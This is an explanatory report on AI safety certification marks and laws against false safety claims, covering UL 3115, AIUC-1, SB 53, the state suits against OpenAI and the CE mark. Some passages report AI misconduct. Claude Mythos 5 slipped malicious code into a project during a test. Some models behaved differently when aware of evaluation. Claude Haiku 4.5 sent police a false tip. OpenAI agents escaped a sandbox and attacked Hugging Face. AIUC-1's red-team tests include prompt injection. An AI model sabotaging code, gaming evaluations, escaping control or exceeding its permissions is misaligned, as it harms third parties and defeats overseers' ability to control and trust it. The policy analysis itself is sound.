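In September, Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that it had not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the program may well fulfill that pledge and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman described.

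The four assessors will examine how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company guards and monitors them. If they find the safeguards weak, customers will have reason to doubt the protection that a High label implies. OpenAI does not say the assessors will check whether a model has reached High or Critical, so a model that the company wrongly rated below High could go through the pilot without anyone correcting its tier.

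## Certification marks now offered for AI: UL, Fairly Trained and "human-made" labels

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI publish findings, but they do not award a mark that a company can put on its product. Other organizations now sell such marks, mostly to makers of ordinary AI products such as building controls and accounting software. No mark seems to exist for a frontier model's safety tier.

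### UL's mark for AI products

UL Solutions, which runs the testing business behind the UL mark, began certifying AI products in November 2025. The mark survived the plastic-conduit case in 1990. According to a filing with the USPTO's trademark board, the letters UL were first used in 1937 and registered for electrical equipment in 1964. An AI company that put them on its software without permission would risk a lawsuit.

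Manufacturers usually earn the mark by meeting a UL Standard. None existed for AI, so UL Solutions wrote an "Outline of Investigation", UL 3115. The company describes such outlines as safety criteria for new technologies without an established standard (UL Solutions, 2025). It published UL 3115 on October 31 and began selling certification three days later.

Robert Slone, chief scientist at UL Solutions, says in the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the advantage of an outline is that the company can update it quickly. The drawback is that the same company writes the rules and sells the certificates. According to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*, American and Canadian standards bodies have listed work on a consensus version.

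UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes up to six stages. A company that wanted the mark for a customer-service chatbot, one of the listed uses, would go through them roughly as follows:

1. The company and UL agree on what the chatbot is for and which of its functions use AI.
2. UL decides which requirements apply and where the evaluation ends.
3. UL looks at the product and its interface, including whether a person can override the AI.
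4. UL reviews how the company manages quality and risk.
5. UL reviews the design and the evidence from testing, including cybersecurity.
6. UL reports its findings, supports the company in fixing faults, and decides whether to certify.

The requirements cover robustness, fairness, privacy, record-keeping and human oversight. A company that does poorly at first can correct the faults before the certification decision.

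UL may do less testing than buyers expect. Slone said in May 2026 that the company delivered the service "entirely through document review", with no physical testing, but in the same interview he said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". Two months later, UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) described the framework as a way to evaluate how AI systems behave in real-world conditions. These statements are compatible if customers run the tests and UL reads the results. In that case, the mark shows that a company has good records of its own testing. Buyers who know UL for sending inspectors into factories could easily take the mark to mean more.

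A certificate covers one version of a product for one use. AI CERTs reports that it lasts three years with annual surveillance, and that UL can suspend it without notice if the product changes. AI CERTs is a weak source because it sells AI training and its article carries a notice that AI may have written some of it, but Slone also stresses monitoring and recertification.

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March. One went to an AI agent from Qcells that forecasts energy supply and demand for data centers, and the other to Omniconn's platform for managing buildings. Safe behavior is fairly easy to define for both systems because their jobs are narrow. It is much harder to define for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for everything from homework to chemistry.

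UL also sells advice on developing AI responsibly, which it offers alongside certification on its AI pages. However, it tells medical-device makers that it cannot sell consulting to customers whose devices it assesses as an approval body under European rules.

### Certificates for the company's process

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains that it sets requirements for an organization's policies, roles and processes, while UL 3115 applies to a particular product.

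ISO writes the standard but does not certify companies. Separate firms audit companies against it, and national accreditation bodies check the auditors. The American accreditation body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for this work in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that was itself accredited in May 2025. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, covers how auditors should monitor and recertify clients and suspend or withdraw certificates, according to a summary by iTeh Standards.

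UL 3115 has no comparable outside check on the certifier, but the ISO certificate is less useful to someone worried about a particular model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and the certificate would have read the same whether the company's newest model needed ASL-2 or ASL-3 safeguards. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics and industry experts complained that early drafts of management standards for AI deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" undefined. A company could therefore have orderly processes for managing its AI but set goals that were too weak.

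Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, offers a seal for AI products. According to Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, the seal is based primarily on how a company develops its product and lasts two years, with annual audits. Nemko does not test the model itself for bias or accuracy, though it is exploring tests of its own. It discloses this on its website, but a shopper sees only the seal on the product and may assume that the model was tested, much as Fromer's hypothetical buyers read "lighter than similar products" as "under five pounds".

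### Fairly Trained

Fairly Trained certifies that a developer had permission to use its training data. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, launched the nonprofit in January 2024. Most of the first nine companies it certified made music or other audio. A developer that relies on the American doctrine of fair use to train on unlicensed work cannot qualify.

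Permission to use training data is easier to define than safety, because a developer either had the right to use a recording or did not. But outsiders can rarely see a complete training set, so the certifier has to rely heavily on what the developer submits. The Fairly Trained mark is useful to a film studio that fears copyright suits. It does not indicate how dangerous a model is, since a model trained entirely on licensed textbooks could still help someone build weapons.

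### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The mark with the most demanding tests is AIUC-1, which certifies AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending email or running code). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded startup, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

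Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the company fill any gaps. It then attacks the agent, for example by trying to make it invent facts, leak data, use its tools unsafely, or obey instructions hidden in material it reads. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor, so he has an interest in the standard's success.

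After certification, AIUC-1 requires test attacks every quarter and a review of controls every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that keeps a public registry of cloud and AI providers. Since June, certified companies have been able to display the mark in that registry, where buyers can look it up.

KPMG earned the certificate for an agent that interviews its staff and summarizes what they know. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 tests of the agent found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The number of tests reflects the effort involved, but a buyer would need failure rates to compare two agents. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG's American firm, said the certificate was evidence of rigor but did not provide "immunity from risks". The coding companies Cursor and Lovable also have certificates, and the accounting-software company BlackLine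 earned one in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is cautious about the value of AIUC-1 certification. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance that depends on certification. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated.

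AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This would be an advantage over TRUSTe, which earned fees from its members and did not pay for their misconduct. The size of the advantage depends on who pays the claims. AIUC might earn only a commission on policies that a partner insurer backs. The partner would then bear much of the immediate loss from lax certificates, though AIUC would eventually lose its commissions and its reputation.

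Zeltser also objects that no outside authority stands behind AIUC's accreditation of auditors. That may be changing. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that AIUC had formed a partnership with the American Institute of CPAs, which governs SOC 2, the security report that software buyers routinely request. The partnership will mean more if the institute supervises the auditors than if it only lends its name.

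AIUC-1 is weakest in the area closest to safety tiers. Its "society" controls are meant to prevent an agent from helping with cyberattacks or threatening national security, but Zeltser warns that companies can satisfy some of them with documents alone. A buyer might have results from 900 tests showing that an agent rarely makes things up, but only a policy document on whether it would help an attacker.

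### Rival labels for human work

Writers, musicians and film-makers are trying to certify that work was made without AI. Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* counts at least eight initiatives competing to become the equivalent of the Fair Trade mark, with badges such as "AI free" and "Proudly Human". Some let creators download a badge with little or no verification, while others charge for an audit by analysts who use AI-detection software.

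Human work is also hard to define, because everyday software now includes AI. A novelist whose word processor rewrites an awkward sentence might qualify under one scheme and fail under another. A reader who sees two of these badges in a bookshop cannot tell whether they mean the same thing or whether anyone checked the claims.

None of the plainest names is a registered mark yet. GleanMark, a company that sells trademark data, counted ten American applications since 2023 that contain the phrase "certified human" (*You can brand humanity. You can't certify it yet*, 2026). By late August, applicants had abandoned two of them, and another applicant was appealing a final refusal. Several other applications had received objections or suspensions. Certification marks of any kind are rare, making up 4,806 of the 3,648,971 live registrations GleanMark found, or about one in 760.

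Only four of the ten applicants' filings asked for a certification mark. GleanMark says the rest asked for an ordinary trademark while describing a service that certifies other people's work. That seems slightly oversimplified, because one applicant, Benjamin Clifford, filed the same three words twice on the same day, once as an ordinary trademark for shirts, jackets and hats and once as a certification mark for creative work by humans. The trademark office approved the clothing application for publication within five months. It objected to the certification application and then suspended it.

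GleanMark blames the lack of an audit. It points to CERTIFIED HUMANE, a farm animal welfare mark registered since 2009, whose standards inspectors can check on site. This is probably part of the explanation, since applicants must file their standards and a standard for "human-made" is hard to write. But the trademark office does not require proof that a certifier's tests work. It also often suspends an application while it deals with an earlier one for a similar name, so applicants who all want "certified human" are likely to get in each other's way. The words have the same weakness as "open source", because every author who works without AI has a fair reason to use them.

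Patience and a less obvious name may help applicants. The application closest to success is for HUMAN CERTIFIED WRITTEN BY REAL HUMANS, a mark for books that the trademark office allowed in May 2026. Mexico's tequila council waited almost 14 years for the American registration of TEQUILA. An invented name for a safety tier would avoid the difficulty of registering ordinary words, but its owner would still need a standard to file.

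### What a mark for safety tiers could be worth

A developer that spends heavily on safeguards has no easy way to prove it. A rival can spend less, write its own safety scale and describe its model in equally reassuring terms. If an independent mark were hard to earn without good safeguards, customers could pay more for models that had it, and insurers could charge those customers less. Developers with good safeguards would then recover some of what they spent on them.

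NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) made a similar case and offered Energy Star as a model. It suggested lawmakers could also give certified companies some protection from liability. That would attract applicants, but a company that wanted only the protection would look for the most lenient certifier, just as dishonest websites had reason to buy a lax privacy seal.

No one seems to have measured whether certified AI products sell for more, and the other evidence is thin. KPMG and BlackLine thought their certificates were worth announcing, and Sigman says corporate buyers increasingly ask vendors about AI governance.

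### What it would take to certify a tier

An independent body that wanted to certify that a model's safeguards met the ASL-3 level would first need a written standard with criteria that different assessors would apply in the same way. Anthropic has published its own standard, but company executives make the final judgment about whether a risk assessment is adequate. UL 3115 and AIUC-1 show that organizations can write standards for AI and revise them quickly, but both deal mainly with the risks of particular products and do not specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

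The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group argued that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle such questions and that governments should set the objectives. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a certification process proportionate to the risks "as we see it". Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, objects that whoever counts as "we" would have the power to decide which evidence justifies releasing a model.

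The body would also need repeatable tests. It could test safeguards fairly well by giving outside experts a fixed number of hours to break them and counting the successes. It is harder to test how a model behaves when it has freedom to act. Brinsa describes a July incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic replayed the situation, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, and newer models did so between zero and 13 percent of the time.

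Anthropic doubted that the newer models did better only because they knew they were in a test. The institute was unsure because those models talked about being evaluated much more often. A certifier that set the limit at 20 percent would have passed all the newer models without knowing whether they would behave as well outside the test. Better tests may solve this, but for now a pass mark would suggest more certainty than either organization had.

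A certifier would also need access to the model. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have it because the companies agreed. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute early access, for reasons it has not explained and that may not be entirely its own. A certifier would have one advantage over the institute, because it could refuse the mark to any developer that denied it access. It would have to be willing to use that power, though, and UL, whose mark is much better known, has settled for reading documents.

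The body would then have to retest models after changes. UL certifies one version and AIUC tests every quarter, but someone could publish a way around a model's safeguards the day after either test. The model's surroundings can change too. Brinsa recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to perform example tasks on random webpages, sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip that a spam filter caught. Its instructions forbade logging in and buying things but did not mention submitting forms.

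Brinsa concludes that approval should cover a particular combination of model, permitted actions and safeguards, and should reopen when any of them changes. This sensible rule would stop a developer from doing what Troma did when it showed an uncut film under the cut version's rating. It would also be expensive, since customers frequently give agents new tools. A certifier of safety tiers could reduce the work by covering only the safeguards that the developer runs, whatever the customer builds on top.

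The power to withdraw the mark already exists in law, and the rules for ISO auditors include procedures for doing so, but it would be difficult to use in a market this small. Only about a dozen companies have published frameworks with safety tiers, so a certifier that lived on their fees could lose a large part of its income by expelling one. A public grant or a levy on the whole industry would make the certifier less dependent on those fees.

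The last requirement is rules that would survive an antitrust suit. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that the American Gas Association had denied them its seal of approval after unfair tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held an engineering society liable because volunteers with ties to one manufacturer had used the society's safety code against a rival.

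A tier certifier would therefore need published criteria, an appeals process and evaluators without ties to the applicants' competitors. Developers should also avoid agreeing among themselves to shut uncertified models out of the market. Other certifiers have worked under such rules for decades, so this is probably the easiest requirement to meet.

Many parts of a safety certification for frontier models therefore exist, but no independent body has combined them. AIUC's certification includes quarterly test attacks, UL has a famous mark, and ISO's system has accreditors who check the auditors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found that certifiers invest only when they expect enough demand. Federal purchasing rules helped create that demand for Energy Star, and a government could do the same for a safety tier by buying only certified models.

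## Public law against false safety claims: deception suits, California's SB 53 and the CE mark

Customers have to rely on a developer's own statement of its model's safety tier, but governments can punish the developer if that statement is false. Officials can sue over a label they don't own, so they can sue the company that invented it. Trademark enforcement is unlikely in that case because the owner would have to sue itself.

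### What makes a safety claim deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Since 1983 the FTC has called a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

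If a developer told customers that its model runs under ASL-3 safeguards after switching off the classifiers, the FTC could show that the claim was false by comparing it with the published description of ASL-3. The claim would be material to a university that chose the model because of those safeguards. It would not matter who coined "ASL-3" or whether anyone had registered it.

A developer that says only "our models are safe" is harder to hold liable for deception, because courts treat vague praise as sales talk that reasonable people do not rely on. A developer that publishes a definition of a tier therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes a general promise. Deception is hardest to prove when a developer reads ambiguous test results generously and places its model below a threshold. The FTC would have to show that the developer had no reasonable basis for its reading, and most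 of the evidence would be in the developer's own files.

Only the FTC can sue under section 5. Competitors can bring false-advertising suits under the Lanham Act, as Neo4j did over "open source", but consumers cannot. Every state also has a consumer-protection law, which its attorney general enforces and under which buyers can usually sue. The attorney general may have little to prove. In Iowa, for example, the state can generally win an injunction or refunds for a false claim without proving that anyone relied on it or that the company knew it was false.

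An FTC case usually ends in an order that binds the company for 20 years, like the one against TRUSTe. The commission can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order, but a first false claim may cost the company little. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the provision the FTC had mostly used to win refunds in court does not authorize them.

### FTC cases about AI

Most of the FTC's cases about AI concern exaggerated claims about abilities or earnings. *AI Washing*, a survey written for the International Trademark Association (Fernandes, Glonina et al., 2026), describes the case against Air AI, which sold software that talks to customers by phone. The FTC alleged that the company made unsupported claims about how much buyers would earn and did not honor its refund guarantees.

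A few deception cases have involved claims closer to safety. Evolv sold AI-based security scanners to schools and said they could tell weapons from harmless objects. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had overstated this ability, and pointed to a student who was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had missed. Evolv settled, agreed not to make unsupported claims, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In independent tests, it was 53 percent accurate on ordinary writing.

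In both cases someone could count the errors. It is harder to measure how much a model would help a terrorist, and developers keep the most sensitive tests secret. Fernandes and her co-authors concluded that existing laws against deceptive marketing were generally adequate, although no court had yet made a landmark ruling. Their survey covered companies that exaggerate their use of AI, which an investigator can often expose by looking at how the product works. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued one founder, alleging that he told investors his shopping app ran on AI when contract workers were entering the orders by hand.

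The SEC case matters to Anthropic because the company now has public shareholders. Investors as well as regulators can sue a company over a materially false statement about safety in its prospectus.

The FTC's interest in AI also depends on who runs the commission. In December 2025 it withdrew the previous administration's order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the new administration's AI policy. But Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports in the fall of 2026 that the commission would probably escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

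### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They relied on consumer-protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported in October that the states accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

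Eight states are suing OpenAI, arguing that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to the same article. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

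OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

No court seems to have ruled on the eight suits yet. Judging by its reply, OpenAI will probably argue that it never promised perfection. The states would then have to identify particular statements that a reasonable parent would have taken as a promise, and show that ChatGPT fell short of them. They don't need a safety tier to do this, because they can rely on ordinary marketing, which reaches many more parents than the Preparedness Framework does.

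California's own suit, filed on November 16, is closer to the subject of safety tiers because it concerns what OpenAI said about its precautions. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

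Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that the company was likely to deceive the public, but need not show that it intended to. He added a claim of public nuisance, which concerns the danger itself, so he could win part of the case even if a court found OpenAI's assurances too vague to mislead anyone.

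OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit seemed "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This may be true, but it does not rebut the deception claim, because a lab that publicly admits a problem is in a different position from one that says it has the problem under control.

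Private groups can use the same California law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under it, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs have to show that the practice cost them money or property. California's courts have let organizations count what they spent responding to a practice as such a loss, but the defendants will probably contest that.

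### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, specifically addresses developers' safety frameworks. Most of its duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it.

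The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

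The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. The thresholds may be tiered. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

SB 53 then prohibits two kinds of statement:

- No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
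- A large developer may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework.

Neither ban covers a developer that spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds for what it said. A developer that honestly misjudged a difficult test would therefore probably escape liability, but one that announced ASL-3 safeguards it knew it had switched off would not.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company with a duty to publish. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Bonta's choice of the older Unfair Competition Law is understandable, since it has no such exception. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that complies with it can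 still face a deception suit.

SB 53 makes a developer's tiers binding, but the developer still decides what they mean. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and needs no one's approval for either. The law would have let Anthropic narrow its ASL-3 security standard just before activating it and explain the change up to three weeks after activation. Anthropic already explained its changes, so the rule would most affect more secretive developers.

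Nobody routinely checks the claims, either. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) calls the law a good first step on transparency but objects that it has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and sets no minimum standard for them. Without a minimum, a company can easily keep its commitments by promising little. The law also does not require a company that discovers a catastrophic risk to reduce it.

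A penalty for misleading statements might also encourage developers to say less about danger. Commenters debated this under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One concluded that banning such statements does more good than harm as long as developers must also publish fairly detailed information about catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires this, although developers may redact trade secrets and material that affects security.

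### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, and its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. Midas alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

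OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a High model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal advisory group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that kind of autonomy, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of long tasks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous.

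The dispute was about what OpenAI's own label required. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it may have told the public something different. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and its good-faith exception may encourage vague drafting, since a developer can more easily call its reading reasonable when the text allows several.

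The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not seem to have brought any case under SB 53 since. The Hugging Face attack did not lead to one, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover it. This is partly because SB 53's definitions require developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute.

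### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, a few months before California acted. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California had given up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

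New York then moved toward California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban on risky releases. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, and New York, like California, will hold them to tiers that they write themselves. They will also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

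### How the CE mark works

The European Union writes the standard itself, at least in outline, and lets many makers decide whether their products meet it. The CE mark on a toy or a toaster is the maker's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. For many products no outsider has checked that declaration, though people can easily mistake the mark for an official seal of approval.

The EU's AI Act extends the mark to "high-risk" AI systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to:

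1. Manage the software's risks, test its accuracy and make sure that people can oversee it.
2. Write a technical file that shows how it did so.
3. Check the system against the Act's requirements itself.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark, which can be digital.
5. Keep the file for ten years in case the authorities ask for it.

Makers of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside examiner, known as a notified body, if they have not fully followed official standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products.

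Unlike a film rating, the CE mark is compulsory for high-risk AI systems sold in the EU. National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, order a maker to fix a false mark, and take the system off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum for a large company is far higher than SB 53's $1 million.

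Makers do not have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were to begin applying in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

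Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Act presumes that a maker who follows these standards has complied. Without them, each maker has to decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which makes its declaration less informative. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so better standards alone would hardly satisfy her.

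### False CE marks on ordinary goods

Evidence from toys suggests that self-declaration works poorly when few people check. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought more than 100 toys from outside sellers on online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that about 80 percent failed EU safety requirements. A toy must have a CE mark to be sold in the EU, so on these toys the mark was either missing or false. The association's members compete with such sellers, which gives it an interest in the result, and it did not test a random sample of all toys. Still, the result shows that a dishonest maker can print the mark cheaply and sell through a website that does not check.

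Outside checks do not always prevent fraud. The French company PIP sold CE-marked breast implants while secretly filling many of them with unapproved industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system for years before French authorities stopped the sales in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body, as such outside certifiers are called, has no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though it must act on evidence that something is wrong. The American court in the UL case had likewise required only reasonable control.

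Buyers can detect a false claim less easily in an AI system than in an implant, which a laboratory can cut open. A buyer cannot easily tell whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, for example, so authorities depend more on the technical file, which the maker writes.

The CE mark also does not cover the models that have safety tiers. It applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model such as Claude is not one by itself. A European employer might see a CE mark on a hiring tool built on Claude, but not on Claude. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice under which developers write their own safety frameworks. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested formal standards for these models, and following the code does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that following formal standards would.

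### How these laws compare with a trademark

| | Who can act | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark law | The mark's owner | Likely confusion about source or approval | An injunction, sometimes damages |
| Deception law | The FTC and attorneys general; buyers or competitors under some laws | A material claim that is likely to mislead | An order, and sometimes refunds or penalties |
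| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A false statement made without good faith or reasonable grounds, or a breach of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| CE mark | National authorities | A system or file that does not meet EU law | Correction, withdrawal and fines |

A trademark owner does not have to wait for a public official to act. The MPA got Meta to change its wording within two months. By contrast, the FTC's order against TRUSTe became final more than two years after the last missed review, and the states took about three years to settle with Meta. A trademark owner can wait as long, though, if the other side fights the claim. ISC2 sued over "Master CISSP" in 2010 and was back before the trial court in 2016.

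Courts can also act before a trial. Under a 2020 amendment to the Lanham Act, courts presume that a trademark owner who is likely to win would suffer irreparable harm from waiting, unless the other side rebuts that presumption. The same presumption applies when a competitor sues over false advertising, so a rival lab that lost customers because a developer claimed safeguards it didn't have might get a faster remedy than the attorney general would.

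European consumer law goes further on labels. It always treats it as unfair for a trader to display a trust mark without the necessary authorization or to claim falsely that a public or private body has approved a product. A 2024 directive extends the ban to sustainability labels that rest on neither a certification scheme nor a public authority, such as a green leaf that a company designs for its own packaging. Member states must apply this ban from September 27, 2026. No equivalent rule exists for AI safety labels. Such a rule would stop developers from using labels such as ASL-3 in consumer advertising unless an outside scheme backed them.

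Trademark law can also forbid a true claim. If a rival copied every ASL-3 safeguard and called its model "ASL-3" without permission, a separate body that owned the term as a certification mark could sue, because customers might think that body had approved the model. An attorney general would have a weak deception case, since the rival would have the safeguards that the label describes.
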